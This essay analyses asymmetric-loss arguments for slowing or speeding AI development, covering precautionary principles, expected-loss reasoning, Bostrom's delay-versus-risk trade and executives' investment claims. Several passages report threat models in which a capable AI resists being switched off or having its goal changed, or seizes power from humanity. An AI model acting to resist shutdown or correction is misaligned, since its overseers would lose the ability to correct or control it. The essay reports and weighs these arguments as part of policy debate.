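# Asymmetric-Loss Arguments for Speeding Up and Slowing Down AI

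## What an asymmetric-loss argument says

An asymmetric-loss argument is an argument that one of two possible errors is so much worse than the other that we should act to avoid it. People reason this way when they insure a house or carry an umbrella when it might rain. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people use this form of argument to support opposite policies. Some defend restraint, meaning any policy that slows, pauses or stops the development or deployment of more capable AI. Others defend acceleration, meaning any policy that maintains or increases the speed of AI development to gain its benefits or a lead sooner.

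In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for restraint. They hold that the possible harm from AI is so large that states have a duty under international law to reduce the threat of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, quoted by the online magazine Inkstick, the Pentagon instead tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (an imperfect fit between what an AI system does and what people want it to do). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has defended his company's spending on AI in much the same terms (Fortune, 2025).

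Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that intervenes early may entrench measures that don't work, and a government that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that either error is worse, and without that claim the dilemma is not an asymmetric-loss argument.

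### The steps of the argument

Applied to a new technology, the argument runs as follows.

1. A decision-maker has two options: to restrain the technology or to proceed with it.
2. The technology is either dangerous or safe, and the decision-maker does not know which.
3. Each option is an error in one of those cases. Proceeding is an error if the technology is dangerous, and restraint is an error if it is safe.
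4. One of these errors would cost far more than the other.
5. Therefore the decision-maker should choose the option that rules out the costlier error.

Decision theorists call the possibilities in step 2 *states*, meaning ways the world might be regardless of what the decision-maker prefers. A *loss* is how bad the result of an option is in a given state. A *miss* is proceeding with a technology that turns out to be dangerous, and a *false alarm* is restraining one that would have been safe.

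Asbestos is a familiar example of a miss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, decision-makers disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time scientists had proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin give genetically modified crops as an example of a false alarm in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Some countries banned the crops despite a nearly unanimous scientific view that they are safe. The paper cites research suggesting that the crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnourishment in African nations that delayed approval.

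A defender of restraint fills in step 4 with the miss and a defender of acceleration fills it in with the false alarm, but they can agree on every earlier step. These steps don't quite fit real arguments. The Pentagon memorandum weighs imperfect alignment against falling behind a rival, which may be harmful whether or not the technology is safe. An argument of that kind needs more states than the two in step 2.

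The move from step 4 to step 5 has a bigger problem, because the first four steps include no estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

### A flood warning

Suppose a town has to decide whether to evacuate before a storm. Evacuating costs 1 million, in buses, shelters and lost work, whether or not the river floods. If people stay, they lose 100 million if the river floods and nothing if it doesn't. For simplicity, suppose evacuating prevents the whole flood loss.

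The *expected loss* of an option is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of a flood is 5 percent, the expected loss of staying is 0.05 × 100 million plus 0.95 × 0, or 5 million.

| Option | Loss if flood | Loss if no flood | Expected loss at 5% chance of flood | Expected loss at 0.5% chance of flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
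| Stay | 100 million | 0 | 5 million | 0.5 million |

At 5 percent the town should evacuate, since an expected loss of 1 million is better than one of 5 million. At 0.5 percent it should stay. The losses are the same in both cases, and a flood without evacuation is a hundred times as costly as a needless evacuation in both. Only the probability has moved, and it has reversed the decision. (The reversal comes at 1 percent, the break-even probability, where the two options have equal expected loss.)

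The five steps are therefore valid only with a further premise, that the worse error is probable enough, given how much worse it is. A larger asymmetry makes this premise easier to satisfy, which is presumably why people find the argument so persuasive when one of the losses is human extinction. Anyone making the argument still has to defend the premise. Druzin and colleagues note that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, add that it is generally agreed to be above zero, and base their case on the size of the harm. Their argument is a legal one and may not need expected losses, but "above zero" is too weak a premise for deciding what to do. A 0.5 percent chance of flood is also above zero, and at that probability the town does better to stay.

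Decision theorists would call the town's situation *risk*, because the town knew the possible outcomes and could use the forecast to assign probabilities to them. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third condition, ignorance, in which the decision-maker can't even list all the outcomes. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody could fill in the last two columns of the table, so the town would need a rule for choosing on the losses alone, and a reason to trust that rule. Anyone making an asymmetric-loss argument should therefore give either a probability or such a rule.

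Most regulators have some evidence, but it's noisy. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models how such a regulator should decide how alarming the evidence must be before blocking an innovation. Kaivanto multiplies the extra loss from wrongly blocking a harmless innovation by the probability that the innovation is harmless, and the extra loss from wrongly allowing a harmful one by the probability that it is harmful. The threshold for blocking depends on the ratio of the first product to the second.

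If the evidence cannot distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, the regulator should block when the ratio is below one and allow when it is above one. For the flood, a needless evacuation costs 1 million more than rightly staying, and a fatal decision to stay costs 99 million more than rightly evacuating. The ratio is about 0.2 at a 5 percent chance of flood and about 2 at 0.5 percent, which gives the same answers as the table. If the evidence can partly distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones, the best policy for a middle range of ratios is to wait and monitor. Blocking or allowing immediately is then right only when one expected cost is much larger than the other, and how much larger it must be depends on how good the science already is.

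### Two meanings of "not acting"

For the town, doing nothing clearly means staying put, but people disagree about what it means with AI. When Bengio and colleagues write of acting too early, they mean a government intervening; if it doesn't, developers carry on. Druzin and colleagues likewise argue that scientific uncertainty cannot justify "regulatory inaction". For the Pentagon, failing to act means failing to build and deploy AI. Both camps could say that inaction would do too much harm, yet recommend opposite policies.

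US officials ran into the same ambiguity with environmental rules that require federal agencies to compare their proposals with a "no action" alternative. *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), from the Council on Environmental Quality, gives "two distinct interpretations" of the term. If an agency is revising an existing programme, such as a land management plan, no action means continuing on the present course. For a proposed new project, it means that the project does not take place. The council has since withdrawn the guidance, but the distinction is useful.

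AI fits both descriptions. For the industry as a whole, which is already operating, "no action" suggests that laboratories continue as they are, but for a proposed data centre or training run it suggests that the project does not happen. Both kinds of inaction have consequences, and the lawyers also told agencies to count what other people would predictably do in response. If an agency refuses permission for a railway, for example, somebody may build a road instead, and the assessment should include the extra trucks.

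The wording matters because people tend to treat whichever option is called inaction as the default and expect the other to be justified. Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. Some defenders of precaution have relied on this idea, reasoning that a duty not to harm outweighs a duty to do good. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that regulating is also an act. If a regulation causes harm, the government has caused it, and the duty not to harm counts against regulating. For a developer, however, building the system is the act and not building it is the omission. The distinction between acts and omissions may well matter morally, but it does not give the developer and the legislature the same default.

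It is better to describe both options in full and compare their outcomes. Renaming the rows of the flood table would not change any of its figures. The descriptions must be specific because, as Kaivanto points out, the loss from a mistaken intervention depends on the intervention. A six-month pause and a permanent ban are both forms of restraint, but if AI turns out to be safe, the ban is a far worse mistake.

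### The precautionary and innovation principles

Governments, activists and industry groups have also tried to settle the default in advance by adopting general principles. The *precautionary principle* is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. The *innovation principle* is the idea that policymakers should consider what society loses when rules block or delay a new technology. Versions of each vary widely in strength. Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle alone.

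The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. A state could follow the principle and still decide that a given measure isn't worth the money. The principle also leaves open who bears the burden of proof (who must produce the evidence, and who loses if there isn't enough of it). It can apply without Knightian uncertainty. As Kaivanto notes, a regulator who assigns probabilities but spreads them widely also lacks full scientific certainty, so the weak version is compatible with comparing expected losses.

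The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* is the usual example of a strong version. The Science and Environmental Health Network brought together scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin in January 1998, and they agreed that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement contains nothing about cost. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The participants also wanted decision-makers to consider all the alternatives, "including no action", meaning not going ahead with the activity.

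Kaivanto quotes an even stronger version from 2002, which would prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this requires certainty that the activity is safe, which is a higher standard than criminal courts require for a conviction.

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, so it affects which error a society makes more often. Requiring developers to prove safety leads to fewer misses and more false alarms than requiring regulators to prove danger. Steel makes a related point about science, that deciding how much evidence is enough to call a technology safe depends on a value judgment about how bad unnecessary regulation is compared with harm. A strong precautionary principle therefore contains an asymmetric-loss argument, because it treats misses as the worse error before anyone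 has looked at the particular technology.

The innovation principle began as a proposal from the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of industrial companies that from 2013 urged EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. Kaivanto reads this conservatively, as a weak principle that regulators should fully count the losses from a false alarm. Read this way, it assigns no burden of proof and is compatible with the weak precautionary principle, since a regulator can count the losses from both false alarms and missed hazards. A less conservative reader might take "address" to mean that regulators must prevent every bad effect on innovation.

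Castro and McLaughlin make a strong version of the argument in their ITIF paper. They start from the claim that the great majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. They conclude that governments should regulate only case by case, when they can reasonably expect that markets, courts and existing law will not suffice and when the potential harm is more than minor. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Kaivanto calls their principle "super-strong" and a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution. That seems too harsh, because Castro and McLaughlin accept safety standards for self-driving cars, for example, and do not require regulators to prove harm with certainty.

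However, they define the precautionary principle only in its strong form, which puts the burden on the developer, so much of their criticism doesn't apply to the United Nations' weak version. They also write that the principle "makes sense" for nuclear power, because getting it wrong can be catastrophic. They therefore accept an asymmetric-loss argument for reactors and reject one for AI. Their case for treating the two differently depends on their belief that an AI catastrophe is wildly improbable. They quote a robotics executive who compares the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, to the chance of someone accidentally building the space station from Legos.

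## The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Unlike Castro and McLaughlin, some people who work on AI safety think an AI catastrophe is quite likely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. But even if he is right, it does not follow that we should slow down. The full argument for restraint has four premises.

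1. An AI catastrophe would be permanent and vast.
2. Delay costs less, and society can recover what it loses.
3. Restraint would make a catastrophe less likely.
4. Without restraint, the chance of a catastrophe is not negligible.

The claims about the two losses supply the asymmetry, and the claim about the chance supplies the probability missing from the bare five-step argument. The flood example assumed that evacuating prevents the whole loss. Nobody can guarantee that a pause would do the same, so anyone arguing for restraint also has to show that it works.

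### The loss would be permanent and vast

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt, explains in *The Problem* why people might not regain control. A system that pursues a goal over a long period will do worse at it if people switch the system off or change its goal. A capable enough system would therefore resist both, and its developers could not correct their mistake.

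On the size of the loss, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive.

"Catastrophe" covers more than extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons and crippling cyberattacks alongside systems that escape human control, and a society could recover from many cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Multiplying that figure by the loss of the whole species is a mistake, because it covers outcomes other than extinction. The calculation needs the probability of extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who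 leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, so the premise still holds for people who share Hubinger's view.

### Delay costs less

Restraint postpones the benefits of AI without necessarily giving them up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want humanity to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) once people know how to do so safely. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous gains in capability but keep current, safe applications available.

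The obvious objection is that people will die while they wait, and a later cure won't bring them back. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people". This reply works only if catastrophe is very likely. If its chance were 10 percent, then nine times in ten those patients would have lived to see the cure. Their other replies don't depend on such a high probability. One is that researchers can go on developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI tools. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them, which is much less likely to work.

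These measures would reduce the harm from delay, but some patients who might have lived would still die. The word "recoverable" therefore applies to humanity's lost progress but not to those patients' lives.

### Restraint would lower the chance

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that whether work on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that the work makes a difference. A Pascal's mugging is an argument that uses an enormous payoff to justify acting on a minuscule probability. People often say that work on AI safety can't be one because p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high. But a pause that cuts the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 49.9 percent does no more good than one that cuts it from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

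Thornley doesn't think this probability is tiny, even for one person. A government or a treaty should have far more influence. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* adds that Pascalian worries are unlikely to apply to a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, even if that risk is a few orders of magnitude harder to reduce than people suppose.

A more practical doubt is whether extra time would make AI much safer. Ozzie Gooen, in *ozziegooen's shortform*, expects that if a major country spent $100 billion on AI safety today, the results would be "highly underwhelming", because the field is speculative and lacks clear measures of progress. If Gooen is right, the danger could be much the same after a long pause. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) replies, in effect, that the alternatives are worse. It considers several ways the world might handle AI, including light regulation and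 countries sabotaging each other's projects, and finds the risk unacceptable in all of them except building the ability to halt development and then using it.

A halt that held would lower the risk while it lasted, because nobody can lose control of a system that hasn't been built. Lowering the risk permanently is harder, because somebody has to use the time well and rivals have to stop too. This premise seems to get the least defence of the four.

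### The chance is not negligible

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to defend concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. He argues that superintelligence will arrive eventually, that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of its arriving within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. Since credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment warrant urgent investigation and precautionary measures, he concludes that AI warrants them too.

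The 1 percent here is the chance that the technology arrives, so the chance of extinction must be lower. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving superintelligence, a 1 percent chance of its arrival would mean a 0.1 percent chance of extinction by that route. Chappell's conclusion is also weaker than a call for restraint, because it leaves open what form the precautions should take.

One commenter objected that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 percent, and that today's language models lack abilities it would need, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Chappell answered that this decade is different because progress has been surprising and many experts are worried. Recent events support Chappell's answer, with Axios describing "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in how much AI systems can do on their own and how much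 they speed up AI research.

The estimates are shaky. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at between 10 and 20 percent, says that anybody who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This uncertainty doesn't justify dismissing the risk, but it can't by itself establish a minimum of 1 percent. We are unsure about many imaginable disasters, and they can't all have a 1 percent chance of happening this decade. The premise therefore requires reasons to think AI in particular is dangerous.

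### From near certainty to one chance in ten

Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have such reasons. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder). Research leaders at MIRI, where Soares is president, put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively.

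MIRI's argument starts from how developers train AI. They run an algorithm that adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. The system may therefore come to pursue something that merely went along with a good score during training. Natural selection similarly favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it left us with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food. Developers normally find such faults by trial and error, but with a superintelligence, the first serious error might kill everyone.

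In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do not advocate the precautionary principle and are not warning about a fringe risk "just to be on the safe side". They think catastrophe is so likely that their argument hardly needs a miss to be worse than a false alarm. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent and restraint would prevent it. The expected loss from proceeding is 0.9 times the loss from a miss, and the expected loss from restraint is 0.1 times the loss from a false alarm. Restraint is better unless a false alarm would be more than nine times as bad as a miss.

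The argument then depends on the 90 percent figure. A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a different critic, says the book argues that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90 percent confident of it. This may clear the book of overconfidence, but a reader who finds the argument plausible and comes away with a probability of 20 percent needs the asymmetry to justify restraint.

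Many people who support restraint are in that reader's position. At 10 percent, restraint is better only if a false alarm would do less than a ninth as much harm as a miss. Most of them don't make this calculation and say instead that a 1-in-10 chance of extinction is intolerable. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

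The comparison is powerful but not quite fair, since we refuse the plane partly because a safer one is available. A patient who will otherwise die may sensibly accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of killing them, and some people think that humanity, with its diseases and ageing, is more like the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to this. The patient consents, but nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. Someone convinced by this reply objects to imposing the risk on people without their consent, and could still object if the expected benefits were larger.

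Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, would tolerate even less risk. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that even a 1 percent chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable, and he concludes that researchers should try every promising technical solution. His position shows that a person can find a risk intolerable and still think the answer is better engineering.

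### Bostrom's trade between delay and risk

If future generations count, the asymmetry becomes so large that the probabilities hardly matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about advanced technology in general in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He starts with the losses caused by delay, even though the argument supports restraint.

The number of lives lost by delaying space settlement looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century is about three billion seconds, so if people live for about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than 10¹³ fewer lives. Bostrom puts the figure at about 10²⁹ if computers could simulate people.

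But extinction would lose all of that future, while delay would lose only a little. Bostrom states the resulting trade-off in one sentence, which rests on the following steps.

1. Suppose the settled future would last *T* years and be worth *v* per year.
2. A delay of *d* years loses *d* × *v*.
3. Cutting the probability of extinction by *r* gains *r* × *T* × *v* in expectation.
4. The loss and the gain are equal when *d* = *r* × *T*.

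Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and *r* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years, so a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of at least that long. The value of a year, *v*, cancels out, so the result is the same whether the future holds 10²³ people or vastly more. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one part in a hundred million. By the same arithmetic, a pause that raised the risk at all would not be worthwhile.

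*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that writers now often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although it originally meant the loss from delay. The two are easy to confuse because Bostrom measures both in potential lives.

The trade depends on adding up everyone's welfare and giving people who might never exist the same weight as the living. On a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If new technology might greatly extend their lives, existing people have a reason to want it soon, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this question in a 2026 paper.

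### If AIs replaced us

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, thinks supporters of delay have misapplied Bostrom's argument. AIs that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid might leave the universe empty. If the AIs' lives were worth as much as ours, human extinction would be terrible for the people killed, but it would not eliminate the astronomical future on which the case for delay depends.

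Utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer care about sentience or preferences and give no weight to species as such. Barnett therefore argues that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species and is not strictly utilitarian. Barnett grants that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or create less value than humans, but says that supporters of delay seldom try to show this.

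The people who replied to Barnett disagreed about what was wrong with the argument. One said that Barnett had offered no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling the other side speciesist. Barnett replied that nobody had evidence either way, so we should suspend judgment. Another answered that the lack of evidence is a reason to delay until researchers can find out what AIs want. Barnett objected that if AIs would create more value, delay would entrench the worse option. That is true, but a society that delays can still hand over to AIs later, whereas it can't recover from being destroyed by them.

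Other commenters appealed to what people want. One argued that existing humans overwhelmingly want humanity to continue, whereas AIs that nobody has created have no preferences to frustrate. Barnett pointed out that people spend little of their income on distant generations. The commenter thought this showed only that people don't expect their savings to affect humanity's survival.

The best reply, suggested by a commenter, is that AIs willing to seize power by violence are likely to be among the less worthy successors, and that a society that took its time could choose better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument. They say they care about minds of every kind, and object to superintelligence partly because it might not be conscious and, even if it were, probably wouldn't fill the universe with flourishing minds.

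To defeat Bostrom's case for trading delay for safety, Barnett needs an AI civilization to be worth practically as much as a human one in expectation, or more. Suppose it would be worth 90 percent as much. Human extinction would then reduce the future's value by a tenth, and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would be worth a delay of one million years instead of 10 million. That is still far longer than any pause people have proposed. The point about violent AIs is a reason to expect less from them, even if we would otherwise suspend judgment and treat the two futures as equally valuable.

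Barnett prefers speed mainly because people alive today might live longer if AI advanced medicine sooner. Barnett's first critic agreed that if future lives count for nothing, a pause is a mistake on utilitarian grounds unless each year of it reduces the risk by about one percentage point. The critic expected a pause to reduce it by notably more than that, but conceded that this belief was more controversial.

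## The argument for acceleration, premise by premise

Supporters of acceleration warn mainly about two losses, apart from the loss of a lead over China, which depends on how rivals respond to each other. Some point to the people who will die before AI can save them. Company executives worry about falling behind competitors who will sell the technology. Each argument depends on how large the loss is, whether speed would prevent it, and how dangerous speed is, but the people who make these arguments seldom say how dangerous they think speed is.

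### Lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Barnett (2026) makes a calmer case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, based largely on what faster AI would bring to billions of people alive today, including quicker medical progress and much greater prosperity.

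About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or 62 million a year, but that total is not an estimate of the deaths that delaying AI would cause. Barnett has estimated that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by a decade, it could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people now living.

We can check these figures with a simple formula. Suppose *D* people die each year, AI would eventually help medicine prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and restraint sets medical progress back by *d* years. Each discovery then comes *d* years late, so the delay causes *s* × *D* × *d* deaths. At today's 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year setback would cause 620 million deaths even if AI could prevent every death. The total would reach a billion only if annual deaths rose by about 60 percent and AI could prevent all of them. Annual deaths will probably rise as the world's population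 ages, but Barnett's figure still looks like an upper limit rather than a central estimate.

If a one-year pause began tomorrow, most of the people who died during it would have died anyway, because the cures would not have been ready. The deaths caused by the pause would come years later, among people who died after a cure would have arrived without the pause but before it actually arrived.

The share *s* matters a great deal. Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, around 2 percent of all deaths. If AI eliminated crashes and nothing else, a ten-year setback would mean 12 million more deaths, about a fiftieth of 620 million.

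Most people die of diseases that become more common with age, so the larger figures require medicine to defeat those diseases and perhaps ageing itself. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that they now think it will happen much sooner.

Counting deaths also doesn't show how much life each person loses. A child whom AI saves from a car crash may live another seventy years, whereas a patient cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart disease at 88. Years of life are a better measure, which is why Bostrom's 2026 paper uses life expectancy.

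### How far a pause would set medicine back

The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to set medicine back by much longer than the pause itself. Investment drives much of the current progress in AI, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Progress would then depend only on the gradual improvement of computer chips. On this view, "if no one builds it, everyone dies", so never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

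This argument at least includes a probability, though "moderate" is vague. But it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Chips would keep improving during an AI winter, and investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, so a pause seems more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, treats the two together for technology in general. Thierer argues that even a call to slow technological change is a call for stasis, and that "stasis will be our ruin as a species". People who want to slow a technology must therefore show that its harms are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because any one of these is enough. Extinction is both irreversible and catastrophic, so a supporter of restraint could pass without showing that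 it is probable. Thierer also trusts societies to adapt through trial and error, which MIRI thinks will fail with superintelligence.

There is good reason to expect a shorter setback, because AI's recent successes in mathematics don't transfer easily to medicine. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that an Anthropic mathematician says he solved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. A computer can check a proof, but doctors have to test a drug on patients, often for years. If researchers already had more promising drugs than they could test, a pause in building better models would delay cures by less than its own length.

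Doctors and scientists could also make more use of the models they already have. Amodei said in September 2026 that even if AI stopped improving, companies would be using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This is a guess about business in general from someone who sells the models, and we can't infer from it how many lives the unused value could save. But if it is even roughly right, a lot of medical progress would still be possible after a halt to new capabilities, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow people to pursue it.

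A critic in Fortune (2023) asked Andreessen whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people do so directly, but the general-purpose model best at designing drugs may be the same one that supporters of restraint want to delay. Exempting medicine from a slowdown therefore wouldn't always protect it from delay.

Better models also wouldn't help every patient. A reader of *The costs of caution* pointed out that many people die of diseases we can already cure, because they can't pay for the treatment, and asked why superhuman AI would change this. AI might make treatments much cheaper. But where poverty is the obstacle, donors and governments could save people without waiting for a more capable model.

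One supporter of restraint has suggested spending $200 billion a year on longevity research instead of AI, at almost no risk of extinction. The reply was that AI would probably achieve more, because humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. That seems plausible, and it is probably the best reason to think more capable models matter. If it's right, *s* could be large for models that don't exist yet. But the argument doesn't establish how soon those models would produce cures, or how much of the same work today's models could do.

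### The missing probability

Andreessen writes that slowing AI *will* cost lives. But patients can benefit from faster AI only if it doesn't kill them first, and the critic in Fortune asked about the lives that AI could end. If faster development has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, it saves an expected (1 − *p*) × *s* × *D* × *d* patients, and the expected deaths from catastrophe count against that number. Andreessen gives no value for *p*, which has the same effect as setting it to zero.

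Barnett doubts that a delay would reduce the danger by more than a tiny amount, but admits to having said little to justify this. Barnett also thinks that the extra time might be used badly, and that governments could enforce a pause only through surveillance and coercion more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons. If so, slowing down would reduce people's freedom as well as lead to some deaths.

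One defender of acceleration compares a government that forcibly halts AI to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. By Steel's reasoning, a government that blocks a cure bears some responsibility for the deaths that follow, but developers who release a dangerous system are also responsible for the people it kills. Calling the deaths caused by a halt murder therefore doesn't settle whether to speed up AI.

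### The risk of building too little

Executives make a different argument for speed. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet, said the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here", NBC DFW reported. If Alphabet built too much, it could put the computers to other uses. Zuckerberg said the same week that many companies might well be overbuilding, but that a company that fell behind would be "out of position" on the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

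In September 2025 Zuckerberg put rough numbers on the comparison. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the greater risk was that Meta would plan for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three.

This gives two of the four entries in a loss table. For simplicity, suppose that Meta loses nothing if it guesses the date correctly.

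| Meta's plan | Superintelligence possible in three years | Superintelligence possible in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Build for three years | 0 | A couple of hundred billion dollars misspent |
| Build for five years | "Out of position" on the most important technology | 0 |

Zuckerberg gave neither a probability for the earlier date nor a cost for being out of position, and the argument depends on both. Suppose building fast would waste $200 billion if the later date is right. If the two dates are equally likely, Meta should build fast as long as being out of position would cost more than $200 billion. If the earlier date has only a 10 percent chance, being out of position would have to cost more than nine times the wasted spending, or $1.8 trillion. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI succeeding, which makes the larger figure harder to believe, though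 a company can survive and still miss an enormous profit.

Both companies have since spent much more. Alphabet began 2026 planning capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion, mostly for data centres and the computers in them. Pichai told reporters in February that the investment "makes sense given the economy we are seeing", according to Fortune. By July Alphabet had raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and it expected to spend even more in 2027 (S&P Global, 2026). In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) cited an 82 percent rise in cloud revenue as evidence of strong demand.

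Alphabet spent about $132 billion in the first nine months of the year. In the third quarter, its capital spending was $9.1 billion more than the cash its business generated (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold bonds and new shares to cover the gap.

Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It had spent more than $85 billion by the end of September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*).

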